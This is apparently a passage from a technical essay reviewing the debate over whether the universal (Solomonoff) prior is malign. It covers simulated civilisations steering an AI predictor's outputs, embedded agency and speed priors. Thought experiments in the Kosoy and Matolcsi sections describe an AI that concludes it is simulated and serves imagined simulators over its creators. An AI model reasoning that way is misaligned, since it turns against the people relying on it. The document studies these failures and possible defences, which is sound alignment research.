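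The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate. Sixty-four cells, each alive or dead, can form about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ patterns, and nobody knows whether any of them would lead to intelligent life. Xu, who claims no expertise here, notes that a pattern of ten cells can grow forever, and that a pattern of twelve can copy itself in a variant called HighLife. Intelligence requires much more than growth and copying, and might need a far larger pattern.

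Xu therefore gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The upper figure leaves room for a starting pattern of about 89 × 89 cells. A program could also fill the grid at random instead. The weights of all the patterns that lead to suitable agents would then add up, so the total weight would depend on how often such agents arise.

Xu compares this range with the amount of data a predictor would have before making an important decision. The data would have to show that someone was using a universal prior, which machine it was based on, and that the decision was important. Xu guesses that this takes at least a megabyte, and concludes that any program that fits the data must be about that long. That would leave almost a million bytes for describing a world whose agents want to influence this particular decision. Xu acknowledges that this reasoning may be backwards.

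The megabyte makes the agents' program look more competitive than it is. An honest program and the agents' program must both encode the unpredictable parts of the data, so those bits cancel when their lengths are compared. Most of the bits needed to specify our laws of physics cancel too, because the agents must single out our universe among all the ones they predict.

It remains to compare the agents' program with the part of the honest program that finds and reads the camera. That part consists of the camera's address, which the last section put at 377 bits, and an output rule of unknown length. If the agents' world takes 16 bytes, or 128 bits, as at the low end of Xu's range, their program would be much shorter. If it takes 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, the honest program is shorter unless its output rule takes more than about 950 bytes. Xu's range is therefore too wide to show which program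 is shorter, even before adding the bits for the agents' motives.

### Do the agents know where to write?

In 2021 the researcher Michael Cohen argued that agents inside a program could not control its output. He considered a Turing machine that simulates a world on its work tapes and writes its predictions on a separate output tape. Nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, so the agents cannot learn anything about the output tape by observing their world.

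The machine in his example has ten states, two symbols, two work tapes and an input tape. It can be in any of 10 × 2³ = 80 situations, and in each it may write a 0, a 1 or nothing. This makes $3^{80}$ (about $10^{38}$) possible output rules. Even if the inhabitants know everything else about the machine, they have no reason to favour any of these rules. However intelligent they are, their guesses cannot do better than the true distribution over rules. A beacon that looks conspicuous to them is no more likely than anything else to affect the output.

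Cohen also doubted that simple locations would be useful. If the agents' world has a high weight after many observations, its output probably depends on complicated features of that world, because a much shorter program could have printed whatever happens at a simple location. To change the output, the agents might have to change features of their society that everyone else cares about.

Christiano agreed that the agents could never be certain of the output rule or get any feedback. But he pointed out that a rule that reads an ordinary camera is also extremely improbable. None of Cohen's $3^{80}$ rules would read one. In the Game of Life, for example, the camera's data might be stored on a moving hard drive made of an irregular mass of cells, and the machine would need many more states to find and read it.

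So the agents only need the rules that read their messages to have more total weight than the rules that read the camera, even if most of their guesses about the rule are wrong. They can target the most probable rules within their control and write messages for many of them at once. Christiano suggests they could send the data in beams of extremely energetic particles, arrange star-sized clumps of matter, or build a quadrillion cameras.

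Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule that reads the real camera has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, and the agents control a thousand rules with a weight of $2^{-900}$ each. Almost all possible rules are still outside the agents' control, but the thousand they do control together have about $2^{110}$ times the weight of the one that reads the camera. The real weights depend on how many bits a rule needs to locate something a civilisation has built to be found, compared with something nobody designed for that purpose.

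Agents who don't know how their bits will be read lose half their weight, but their influence isn't reversed. One of Cohen's points was that for every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally probable machine writes a 0, so agents who can't tell these machines apart seem unable to push a prediction in either direction. But the data the predictor has already seen can rule out one of the two. Suppose it has seen 010011, and the agents encode 0100111 in their world because they want it to expect a 1 next. A rule that flips every bit prints 1011000, which is wrong from the first bit. The rule that copies the bits unchanged fits the data and predicts a 1, as the agents intended.

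Cohen later accepted that the agents have some control. A program's output is likely to be simple relative to the world it simulates, so if the agents write a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in that world, the string becomes more likely to appear in the output. He still thought their control would be very limited.

### Would a false prediction be suicidal?

Agents who believe they exist only because someone is using their world for predictions have a reason not to make a false prediction, since the predictor would stop running their program after its first mistake. Cohen expected most inhabitants to prefer to keep the simulation going, and to oppose any group that wanted to risk it for some influence over another world.

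Christiano replied that nobody runs all the programs in M. A predictor can only reason about what those programs would output, so a false prediction doesn't end anyone's existence. But this makes the agents' motive harder to explain, because their choice can influence the predictor only if its conclusions about them depend on what they would choose. Christiano accepts that agents may disagree about whether this gives them a reason to act. If few think it does, their programs have less weight, and if none do, the argument fails.

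He also thinks the agents could use fewer resources on average by making the attempt only some of the time. A civilisation that makes the attempt with a probability of 1 per cent, and otherwise pursues other goals, loses about 7 bits of weight. Cohen objected that this lowers the expected benefit in the same proportion. Buying a pair of $100 shoes with a probability of 1 per cent lowers the expected cost to $1, but it also lowers the chance of getting the shoes to 1 per cent.

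Christiano answered that influence is not proportional to weight. If the agents' programs outweigh the honest ones by 1,000 to 1, they have about 99.9 per cent of the total weight. If the agents act in only half of the cases, the ratio falls to 500 to 1, but they still have 99.8 per cent. They halve their effort and lose almost no influence, though this works only if they start with a large advantage.

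### A shorter program without any agents

Cohen's other main objection was that a program could get the same savings without simulating a civilisation. It could search through possible worlds for data that people use with a universal prior to make important decisions, and output those data in proportion to their weight under the prior. This direct program would consider only important predictors, as the agents do, but would never falsify the data. Both programs need the same number of bits to single out our camera from the others, so those bits cancel when the two are compared.

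Cohen made rough guesses at the remaining penalties. He was 50 per cent confident that each estimate would fall within its range after another hour's thought.

| What has to be specified | Estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A world where agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| Output that has not begun before they act | 18 | 10–30 |
| A correct guess about an output rule they can control | 40 | 18–150 |
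| Their decision to predict important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| Their decision to lie later | 5 | 1–12 |
| The direct program, without agents | 30 | 18–100 |

The first five estimates add up to 96 bits, so the direct program would have about $2^{66}$ times the weight of the agents' programs. Cohen later lowered the third estimate to 25 bits, which reduces the factor to $2^{51}$.

Christiano proposed replacing the first three items with a program that searches possible worlds for a pattern that agents might create to attract attention. He thought it extremely likely that such a pattern would be easier to specify than an important decision. Cohen's first impression was that the two searches would differ by no more than 8 to 15 bits.

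Suppose the search for agents' messages is 15 bits shorter than the direct program. On Cohen's estimates, the agents' two decisions add 20 bits, so the direct program is 5 bits ahead and has 32 times the weight. But Christiano noted that a search for deliberate messages would mostly find civilisations that had already decided to send them. If this removes the 15 of those 20 bits that are for the decision to send messages, the agents are 10 bits ahead and have about 1,000 times the weight of the direct program. Whether agents could steer the predictions therefore depends on differences of a few bits between programs that nobody has written.

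### The lexical update

The direct program also has to specify which universal prior the predictor uses. Christiano thought this would take many bits, because on a simple machine even a short interpreter for the machine's own language is much longer than the simplest rich universes. Even Tromp's universal program, at 425 bits, is far longer than Cohen's 30-bit estimate for the whole direct program. The program that simulates the agents doesn't need to contain such a description, because the agents can discover that their world is simple on a certain machine and conclude that the predictors who take them seriously probably use that machine.

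In January 2020, a writer known as interstice called this saving the "lexical update", to distinguish it from the "importance update" that comes from ignoring unimportant decisions. At first, interstice argued that the lexical update would bring no overall advantage. Suppose our world is simple on a machine U, but we use a prior based on another machine, U′. Agents in a world that is simple on U′ will mainly care about other such worlds. They would therefore care less about ours, and would lose about as many bits as they saved by knowing which machine we use.

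Christiano replied that the direct program has the same disadvantage, because it also runs on U′ and has to pick out our world by that machine's measure of simplicity. After working through the program lengths again, interstice agreed that the agents save the bits needed to describe U′ in its own language.

The advantage may be smaller than the length of that description, though, because a direct program could include everyone who uses any universal prior, without specifying the machine. If one in a million of them uses U′, this lowers the weight of the U′ users' data by a factor of a million, or about 20 bits. Given Xu's guesses about how common suitable machines are, the lexical update is therefore worth at most about 20 to 30 bits.

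### Randomising the machine

The agents benefit from knowing which machine the predictor uses, so the predictor could try to make the choice unpredictable. Xu suggests basing the choice on very precise historical data. The agents would then have to simulate that part of our history exactly to find out which machine we had chosen. If they couldn't, no civilisation could gain an advantage by specialising in our version of the prior.

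Xu mentions two weaknesses. Exact simulations may take little computation in some worlds, and civilisations that are each simple on a different machine might agree to help one another. The machines also need to differ substantially. If the predictor chooses among machines that can imitate one another with 30-bit translators, the choice can change the odds between the agents' programs and the honest ones by a factor of at most $2^{60}$. Choosing among such machines therefore offers little protection against agents whose advantage is several hundred bits.

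### Channels, costs and rival civilisations

Many simple output rules start reading too early. A rule that reads one cell of the Game of Life from the first step prints a long string before any agents exist, and that string is unlikely to match the predictor's data. But an honest program faces the same problem, because its output rule must wait until the camera exists. Specifying a late starting time need not take many bits if the agents wait for a time with a short description.

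A simple rule might also read a cell at every step, perhaps faster than the agents can simulate the Earth and calculate what to write. Xu replies that they could finish the calculation first and broadcast the results later. If the laws of their world make it impossible to control a cell that quickly, the agents would use the simplest rule they could control.

Computing time is a more serious problem for the agents. M doesn't penalise a program for running slowly, but the agents inside the program have other uses for their computers. To steer predictions, they have to search possible worlds, find important decisions and reconstruct the data behind them. Xu replies that the agents can do much of this work once and reuse it for many predictors. Some worlds also have far more computing power than others, and only a few of the most powerful may need to make the attempt.

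Christiano thought the search would be manageable, but was less sure about reproducing exact histories. If accurate predictions of our data require an exact simulation of our past, that may take too much computation for the agents, and M's predictions from real data could be harmless. This would not help someone who can only reason approximately about M, because they couldn't tell an exact simulation from a slightly inaccurate one any better than the agents could.

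There may also be many civilisations that want different things. If equal numbers of them push a prediction in opposite directions, they might expect to have no effect and not try. Xu replies that each extra bit halves a civilisation's weight, so the simplest one that cares about a decision may have most of the influence. Xu also replies that if a hundred civilisations are equally powerful, each could act with 1 per cent probability and get a hundredth of the influence on average, without wasting resources on competition. They might also agree by reasoning about one another.

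Christiano adds that the incentive depends on how many others are trying. If hardly anyone manipulates M, a civilisation that does so can gain a lot of influence with little effort. The gain becomes small only when manipulators already control most of the weight. Opposing manipulators would not restore accurate predictions. If half of the weight is on programs that predict 0 for the next bit and half is on programs that predict 1, M gives each a probability of one half, even if a program without manipulators would predict the bit with certainty.

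If everyone in every world realises that M is malign and refuses to use it, nobody has a reason to manipulate it. Xu points out that this response fails if some worlds don't notice the problem, or start making decisions with a close approximation of M as soon as they discover it.

### Can computable agents manipulate an uncomputable prior?

Because M is uncomputable, agents in a computable world cannot calculate it or run an exact simulation of anyone who does. The blogger nostalgebraist raised this objection in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) and was unsure what it could mean for such agents to search for universes where people use the prior.

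One commenter replied to nostalgebraist that influencing a predictor can take much less computing power than running it. The n zeros example supports this, since we could identify the points where a change is relatively probable under M without calculating M. The agents could reason the same way, but it is less clear that they could do so accurately enough to control a particular decision, especially if other civilisations are also trying to influence it.

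### A real planet and a simulated one

Dai offered a different version of the argument, in which the agents deceive a predictor about its own surroundings. Wyeth, who quotes it in full, calls the predictor's universe Predictoria and the agents' universe Adversaria. Dai assumes both universes are deterministic and have the same laws, P, but different starting conditions. The agents have colonised Adversaria and built a trillion physical replicas of the predictor's planet, with hidden nanobots that can interfere with important events.

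The shortest programs for the real planet and for one of the replicas have the following lengths:

$$\text{real: } K(P) + K(I_{\text{real}} \mid P) + \text{address of the planet}$$

$$\text{replica: } K(P) + K(I_{\text{sim}} \mid P) + \text{address of the replica}$$

Here $I_{\text{real}}$ and $I_{\text{sim}}$ are the starting conditions of the two universes. The replica's program doesn't have to describe the nanobots or the plan for using them, because Adversaria's inhabitants develop both as the simulation runs. If the starting conditions are about equally complex and the addresses about equally long, each replica has roughly the same weight as the real planet. A trillion replicas together then have about a trillion times the real planet's weight, an advantage of about 40 bits.

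This advantage cannot keep growing with the number of replicas because, as with the numbered rooms, the weights of all the addresses in one universe add up to at most one. Even if almost every short address in Adversaria led to a replica, the replicas would save only the bits needed for the real planet's address, which takes 78 bits plus some code in Hutter's scheme.

Dai also considered what happens as the predictor keeps observing a normal world. Each observation rules out the replicas whose owners have just interfered, but the owners can shut those replicas down and reuse their resources to build new ones that match the real planet's history so far. Dai concluded that the replicas' combined weight would not fall relative to the real planet's, and that the predictor should constantly expect departures from ordinary physics. This conclusion requires advanced civilisations to build such replicas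 fairly often, though the number of replicas could make up for some civilisations choosing not to.

Wyeth answers that a complete hypothesis must also specify when the interference happens. The hypothesis that "the simulators will interfere at some point" divides its weight among all possible times, and times with short descriptions get the largest shares. Only about a million moments can have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer. In a billion seconds (about 32 years), that is at most one second in a thousand. As time passes, easily described moments become rarer, and the predictor should eventually learn that its world is not one where simulators interfere.

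This does not make the early predictions safe. The complexity of a moment grows very slowly with time, so Wyeth accepts that fear of interference could influence the predictor for many years, especially around important events. A moment such as "just after the first important decision that relies on M" also has a short description, however late it occurs.

### Wyeth's obstacles

Wyeth at first rejected the malign prior argument because Adversaria's program must specify the predictor's planet as well as Adversaria's laws. He changed his mind after discussions at a conference on agent foundations. Adversaria's inhabitants only want to influence decision-makers, so their program can leave out most of the planet's address. A benign program has to specify that its data come from a robot's sensor rather than from a dust cloud. Wyeth could not tell whether specifying this takes more or fewer bits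 than specifying Adversaria's laws.

He then lists what the argument requires of Adversaria:

- Its program must be short.
- Intelligent life must evolve there without an explicit description in the program. If the program contained a description of intelligence, an honest program could use the same description to find the predictor.
- This probably has to happen fairly quickly, because it may take too many bits to specify a simulation that runs very late. Wyeth credits this point to Abram Demski.
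- The inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other mathematically possible worlds, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.
- They need enough computing power to run many simulations.
- They may have to coordinate with similar civilisations in other worlds. This could be difficult, because none of them can calculate M and so they may struggle to reason about one another.

The predictor's world must also be computable and preferably simple, or the simulators would need far more simulations to include it. The predictor must be able to reason about Adversaria, although it can probably do so only approximately.

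If each of the six conditions on Adversaria held in only one world in a thousand, independently of the others, together they would carry a penalty of about 60 bits. That is far less than the camera's 377-bit address, so a long list of conditions matters less here than it usually would. The condition on the predictor's reasoning is different, because no reduction in program length can make up for a predictor that can't work out what the simulators want.

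Wyeth concludes that the argument "isn't obviously logically flawed", but guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice. Even if all the conditions hold, Adversaria has no overwhelming advantage at the start, and it loses weight as the predictor's observations keep following ordinary physics. He came to take the argument more seriously because M does not model its predictions as coming from a computer inside the world it is predicting.

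## Does the prior leave out the predictor's own place in the world?

The definition of M does not mention a predictor. A program gets its weight for printing the data, even if the world it simulates contains no machine that receives them. AIXI is also outside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is running their mind. Events in the environment can change what AIXI observes, but not its rule for choosing actions.

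Researchers call an agent Cartesian when it is treated as separate from the world it predicts, after René Descartes, who thought the mind was separate from the physical world. A real predictor is a physical object that other objects can damage or copy. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that a physical agent's models have to fit inside the world they describe, and that the agent has to reason about itself. Soares, in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes the corresponding induction problem as using sensory data to infer a universe that contains the agent and carries out its computations. Solomonoff's version requires only a program that prints the data.

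### The bits that locate a sensor

M gives the same starting weight to two output rules of equal length, even if one reads a robot's camera and the other reads a point inside a star. A predictor that took its own existence for granted would give the camera rule more weight, because it would expect its data to come from a sensor connected to a computer.

Suppose that $10^{20}$ sensors in the history of the observable universe supply data to predictors (the number is invented). Picking out one of them takes about 67 bits, compared with 377 for an arbitrary place and time. A prior that assumed a predictor exists would therefore shorten an honest program by about 310 bits.

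The agents in the malign prior argument already get most of this saving, because they target only decision-makers. An honest program has to describe what a decision-maker is. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth suggests a limit on how much longer this makes the program. Intelligent life fills the agents' world, so a short addition to that world's program should be enough to define intelligence. An honest program could include the agents' world only to get this definition, then use the definition to find the predictor in our world. It would be longer than the agents' program only by the length of the addition, which nobody has estimated.

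Wyeth originally thought that M's prediction was correct. If M gave a high probability to a simulation whose owners would interfere, then people should too, and there would be no attack. He now thinks the prediction is a mistake that people can avoid. He compares the malign prior argument to an argument for believing in God. On that argument, it seems surprising to be a thinking being rather than a rock, so perhaps a thinking creator made the world and takes an interest in you, and you should therefore do what the creator wants. This kind of argument has more force under M than it might for us, because under M it really is surprising for the data to come from a thinking machine.

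Even so, Wyeth guesses that M is not malign in practice, and he notes that the argument may not apply to the approximations a real robot would have to use.

### Kosoy's three conditions

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in agent foundations, thinks the problem goes well beyond M. In her review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, she argues that it can arise for any predictor that prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses from its own point of view, and is intelligent enough to work out what other civilisations might want.

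You wake up without memories in a chalk circle. Seven wizards call you the Holy One and ask you to save their world. You want to help whoever summoned you. You soon understand the world's laws, which are simple, but they don't explain why you are the Holy One rather than a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. So you study which simple universes produce intelligent life and what that life tends to want, a subject Kosoy calls metacosmology. You discover that many civilisations would simulate this world from the Holy One's point of view and would store the simulation in a place that a short rule could specify. The simulation hypothesis doesn't explain the laws any better, but it does explain why you see the world as the Holy One. You conclude that the simulators summoned you, so you serve them instead of the wizards.

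The simulators in this story gain their advantage from what Kosoy calls bridge rules, which connect a universe to one agent's observations, as the output rule does in M. Nothing in the story depends on uncomputable predictions. She thinks relying on an AI being too weak for metacosmology would be dangerous, because that protection disappears as AI improves. A robust defence probably has to remove the Cartesian point of view. The argument is informal, and Kosoy leaves the formal analysis for later.

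One commenter objected that people don't reason like this, and that someone who found a metacosmological argument for stabbing their family would doubt whether they should be thinking about metacosmology at all. Kosoy replied that people feel this doubt because nobody knows any metacosmology. She also noted that the conclusion depends on who is reasoning. A milkmaid has little reason to think anyone would simulate her to influence her decisions, so an AI and its user could follow the same rules and still disagree.

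### Should a reasonable person expect to be in a simulation?

Matolcsi (2024) removes M almost entirely from the argument in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*. In his example, humanity has built an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. During a dispute with an alien civilisation, people ask the Oracle how likely their President is to approve of the outcome ten years later if they go to war, and how likely if they give in.

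By ordinary reasoning, war would probably work out better. But a simulation containing only the Oracle and its observations would take little computing power, and there might be millions of them for every real decision of this kind. The Oracle concludes that it is probably in one. It estimates that the simulators' values are closer to the aliens' than to ours, and expects them to show it a satisfied President if it recommends giving in. It therefore predicts that giving in will work out better.

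A farmer whose planet now belongs to the aliens objects that nobody would simulate a poor farmer in detail just to fool an Oracle. The Oracle replies that this would be a good point if the farmer existed beyond the one sentence it has heard. Both may be reasoning correctly from their own evidence, but the people who rely on the Oracle are in the farmer's position.

Matolcsi thinks asking for a probability was a bigger mistake. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated decisions for every real one, and the real one affects a million times as many resources as each simulated one. The chance of facing the real decision is about 0.1 per cent, but that decision contributes 1,000 times as much to the expected result as all the simulated ones together. Someone who cares about the total consequences should therefore choose as if the decision were real.

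He applies this to himself. He thinks he is probably in a simulation when he is writing about simulations, and that there is a decent chance he will soon see a message of thanks in the sky. But he would refuse a $100 bet on it, because the money would be nearly worthless if he won.

We cannot simply count simulations in an infinite universe, but M can give more weight to those with shorter descriptions, as in UDASSA. The simulators then need a simple universe and an easily described place in it, and a single simulation may be enough. Matolcsi thinks the two arguments are otherwise the same, although he finds it odd to weight moments this way. A friend who accepts the theory told him that we benefited greatly from creating the hottest object in the known universe, because it made our location easier to describe.

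I think a reasonable person can accept part of this. If there are good grounds to believe that simulations of people like us are common, we may well be in one, though by Matolcsi's reasoning that should change little. But M also gives simulators more weight because they explain why the data come from a predictor. Anyone who makes a prediction is a predictor, so a person has no reason to count being one as evidence for simulators.

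AIXI cannot use Matolcsi's correction because AIXI values only its own rewards, and a reward from a simulator counts as much as any other. Matolcsi admits that he has no good answer for selfish people either.

### Approximations inside approximations

Simulators in a computable world can only approximate a predictor that uses M. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist raised this problem and reported not having seen anyone mention it explicitly in the earlier debate.

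If agents inside M's programs could calculate M, the predictor they reason about would be the same M that contains them, and we would have only one object to study. If they can only approximate M, their approximation is a different object. It may contain simulated agents of its own, who use a still coarser approximation, and so on. The original agents' behaviour depends on this whole series, and nostalgebraist did not know whether it converges.

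A small error can sometimes make a result badly wrong. For example, a calculation of the forces on a wing can be far off if it ignores the very thin layer of slower air at the wing's surface. nostalgebraist suspected that treating the agents' knowledge of M as perfect was a similar mistake.

One reply was that coarse inner models often work well. A chess program can find good moves even if it assumes that both players move at random later in the game. The problem also arises with computable priors. A finite list of programs that always halt might still include some that simulate clever agents, but those agents could not make their predictions by running every program on the list, because the list includes the program that simulates them.

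Another reply uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs which can themselves consult the device. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to print a 1, then prints a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle must answer at random, and the program prints a 1 exactly half of the time.

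Critics worried that the simulators' messages would turn into random noise in the same way. If the simulators instead try to make the oracle's prediction come true, several predictions may be consistent, and nothing determines which one the oracle gives. A defender answered that this can still leave a lot of information. If only two of $2^{100}$ possible messages are consistent, the oracle has supplied 99 of the 100 bits. Nobody in the exchange had a formal model of the simulators' situation, so it remained unclear which case applies.

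### Can an agent refuse to be influenced?

Simulators have a reason to simulate an agent only if it will act on its beliefs about them. A commenter on Wyeth's post therefore argued that the malign prior is more a problem of decision theory, the study of how to choose, than of prediction. If an agent reliably ignores what simulators want, they have no reason to reproduce its observations, and the hypothesis that it is in their simulation loses its support.

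Others answered that an agent needs beliefs before it can make any decision, and those beliefs come from its prior. Malign hypotheses would lead the agent's model of the world to predict that most available actions will have terrible results, and nothing would mark those predictions as malign. To ignore them, the agent would have to believe that someone had planted them, and that belief would also come from the prior.

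The refusal could work for an agent that chooses a policy in advance and considers how simulators would respond to it. But AIXI's environment programs take its actions as input, not the policy behind them, so in its own calculations a refusal cannot lower the weight of a program that has matched the data so far.

A commenter on Xu's post proposed an agent that cares directly about the state of the world and uses induction only to work out how its decisions affect it. Malign hypotheses might then dominate the agent's predictions about its own experiences without dominating its choices, much as in Matolcsi's bet. But if the agent has to learn what matters by predicting a person's behaviour, it becomes vulnerable to malign hypotheses again.

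### One prior for actions and observations

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to use programs that print its actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It applies M to the whole history, so each action it takes is evidence for the programs that predicted it. Researchers had usually assumed this approach would fail, but nobody had proved it.

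Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI on a simple environment that returns whichever bit the agent has just chosen. AIXI's usual mixture includes this environment, so the probability it gives to the whole sequence of returned bits never falls below a fixed positive number. They prove that for joint AIXI, the corresponding probability falls to zero on some sequences of actions. On these sequences, the probability it gives to the next copied bit is below 1 by at least a fixed amount infinitely often. If that probability were 0.9 on a hundred occasions, for example, the combined probability would already be below 0.00003.

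Normalising M removes this failure. Normalised M eventually predicts any deterministic environment that keeps producing output, whatever actions the agent takes. The earlier result that M learns to predict the second bit of each identical pair also needs normalisation if the other bits are arbitrary. Together, the two theorems imply that the unnormalised model puts the lost probability on programs that print nothing more, not on the wrong bit.

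Neither theorem shows how joint AIXI would behave in practice. The failure requires an uncomputable sequence of actions, which the agent might never choose. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because joint AIXI's policy is harder to compute than the programs in its prior, so the usual convergence theorems do not cover its actions. It is an open problem whether the normalised version also learns random environments.

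### Agents that belong to their own hypotheses

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also use a single mixture for actions and observations. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that contains the agent along with everything else. They prove that if the mixture dominates the true universe, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth, its predictions of both the agent's actions and its observations converge to the true probabilities.

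Joint AIXI does not meet the condition, because a universe that contains it is too hard to compute to be among its hypotheses. We cannot fix this just by adding that universe, because the addition would change the agent's forecasts and perhaps its behaviour, and the universe containing the changed agent might also be missing.

Meulemans and colleagues solve this with reflective oracles. They prove that an embedded version of AIXI can run on a machine with such an oracle, and that its hypotheses include every universe that combines the agent with an environment running on the same kind of machine. When several of these agents share a world, they eventually predict each other's actions accurately. A drawback is that when a program never answers, the oracle arbitrarily assigns the missing probability to 0 or 1.

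They also introduce a "reflective universal inductor", a mixture over programs that can query the mixture's own predictions. They prove that one exists and that its predictions converge in every universe it covers. Like M, the inductor leaves the missing probability out. But its programs can make only a limited number of queries per output bit, so agents that use it can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

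These mixtures favour worlds where agents resemble one another, because a program can include the agents' shared code once and reuse it. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two identical agents takes little more than 1,000, while describing two unrelated agents of the same complexity takes about 2,000. An embedded agent can therefore treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An embedded agent that knows it is playing against an exact copy of itself has a reason to cooperate.

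Accurate predictions do not guarantee good choices. An agent may believe that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous, and so never find out that this is false. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs that experience never contradicts and under which each agent's policy is its best choice. Threats from simulators could have the same effect. A commenter on Wyeth's post noted that an agent can discover a false promise by doing what the simulators want and receiving no reward. But if it always gives in to a threat, it never learns whether the threat was empty.

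A second reviewer of Xu's post expected malign hypotheses to disappear once researchers understood embedded agents. M's error bounds apply only to computable worlds, and a world that contains M, or reacts to its forecasts, need not be computable. A commenter replied that malign agents could still wait for an important decision where the predictor gets no feedback, and suspected that reflective oracles would leave the problem unchanged.

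I think the commenter is right about the mixtures that Meulemans and colleagues use. A universe gets its weight by reproducing one agent's history, so an honest program still has to locate that agent. The oracle could even help the simulators, who could consult it instead of approximating M.

### Hypotheses without a point of view

Kosoy's own proposal, infra-Bayesian physicalism, removes the bridge rules. Its hypotheses describe a universe but include no rule for turning that description into one agent's observations. The infra-Bayesian part replaces single probability distributions with sets of them, so that an agent can reason about worlds too complicated for it to model exactly.

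Without bridge rules, simulators gain nothing by putting their data where a short rule can locate it. A malign hypothesis then has to compete on how well it explains the laws of physics, and Kosoy sees no reason why it should do better than the true one. She expects some malign hypotheses to remain, but without their astronomical advantage.

This could make other safeguards practical, such as having an AI act only when all reasonably probable hypotheses agree. A commenter pointed out that this safeguard fails if malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999 per cent of the probability, so the honest hypothesis has to be within about 30 bits of them. They doubted that removing bridge rules would be enough, because simulators would still benefit from concentrating on important decisions.

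Kosoy did not prove that the remaining gap would be this small. She also suspected that two agents reasoning this way in the same universe would come to share the same beliefs, so an AI and its user would agree about whether they were in a simulation. At the time, she had not stated that theorem exactly or proved it.

Even then, both might come to believe in simulators if the evidence supported it. In Kosoy's example, the only known explanation for a physical constant's exact value is that simulators like to simulate worlds with that value.

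## Does charging for running time change what is favoured?

Kosoy's proposal changes what a hypothesis has to describe. Another option is to keep M's programs but penalise them for running time as well as length. In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) objected that M ignores running time and favours data that are extremely hard to compute.

### Length plus the logarithm of time

Levin had already proposed a measure of complexity that counts both:

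$$Kt(x) = \min_p \left[\, \ell(p) + \log_2 t(p,x) \,\right],$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that program p takes to print x. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit, so a program that is a thousand times slower pays about 10 bits.

The formula comes from a schedule for running all programs at once. In phase i, a computer runs every program p of up to i bits for $2^{i-\ell(p)}$ steps. A program that prints x does so in phase i exactly when its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most i. Kt(x) is computable, unlike K(x), because a computer can run the phases in order until x appears.

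Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, turned this measure into a prior by dividing each program's weight in M by its running time:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) = x*} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}.$$

Schmidhuber's speed prior is older and slightly different. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes it using coin tosses. We toss a coin until it lands heads, and if this takes i tosses, we allow the program $2^i$ steps. Each time the program needs another input bit, we toss the coin to choose the bit and halve the time allowance. An extra bit therefore reduces the program's weight twice, once through the coin toss and once through the lost time. Filan and colleagues confirm that, up to a constant factor, a program's weight in Schmidhuber's prior is $2^{-2\ell(p)}/t(p,x)$.

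A cruder method is to discard every program that exceeds a maximum length or running time, and weight the rest by length alone.

Suppose a 100-bit program needs $2^{200}$ steps to print the data, and a 250-bit program needs only $2^{20}$, or about a million. At $10^{18}$ steps per second, the first would take about $4 \times 10^{24}$ times the age of the universe. The table gives each program's total charge in bits.

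| Prior | 100-bit program | 250-bit program | Favoured program |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 100 | 250 | Slow one, by $2^{150}$ |
| Length plus log time | 100 + 200 = 300 | 250 + 20 = 270 | Fast one, by $2^{30}$ |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 200 + 200 = 400 | 500 + 20 = 520 | Slow one, by $2^{120}$ |
| Cut-off at 300 bits and $2^{100}$ steps | over the limit | 250 | Fast one |

Penalising running time reverses the order under the second rule but not under Schmidhuber's, because his prior also doubles the penalty for length. The result under the cut-off depends entirely on the chosen limit. A limit of $2^{201}$ steps would give the same result as M.

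### What speed priors can predict

If a program prints the first n bits of a sequence in t steps, the total log loss of $S_{Kt}$ on those bits is at most the program's length plus $\log_2 t$. For a 100-bit program that takes $n^3$ steps, this bound is about 160 bits when n is one million. The corresponding bound for M is 100 bits, however long the sequence, and for Schmidhuber's prior it is about 260 bits plus a constant.

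The two speed priors differ more when the data are random. A program that prints a particular record of n coin flips typically needs about n bits. $S_{Kt}$ penalises those bits once, as M does. Filan and colleagues prove that $S_{Kt}$ predicts well whenever a polynomial-time program can estimate the true probabilities to within a constant factor. If the loss on each prediction is between 0 and 1, its extra expected loss over n steps grows no faster than $\sqrt{n \log n}$. Schmidhuber's prior penalises the n bits twice, so the same proof gives only a useless bound proportional to n. Filan and colleagues left open whether his prior predicts random sequences well.

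Schmidhuber's prior is easier to compute than $S_{Kt}$. Filan and colleagues show how to approximate it in exponential time, while their method for $S_{Kt}$ takes doubly exponential time. If some program prints the sequence in polynomial time, approximating Schmidhuber's prior takes only polynomial time and approximating $S_{Kt}$ takes exponential time.

Neither prior has a polynomial-time approximation that works on every string. If one existed, Putnam's construction would produce a polynomial-time sequence on which the approximation's predictions were always wrong, but the loss bounds allow only about $\log n$ errors on such a sequence.

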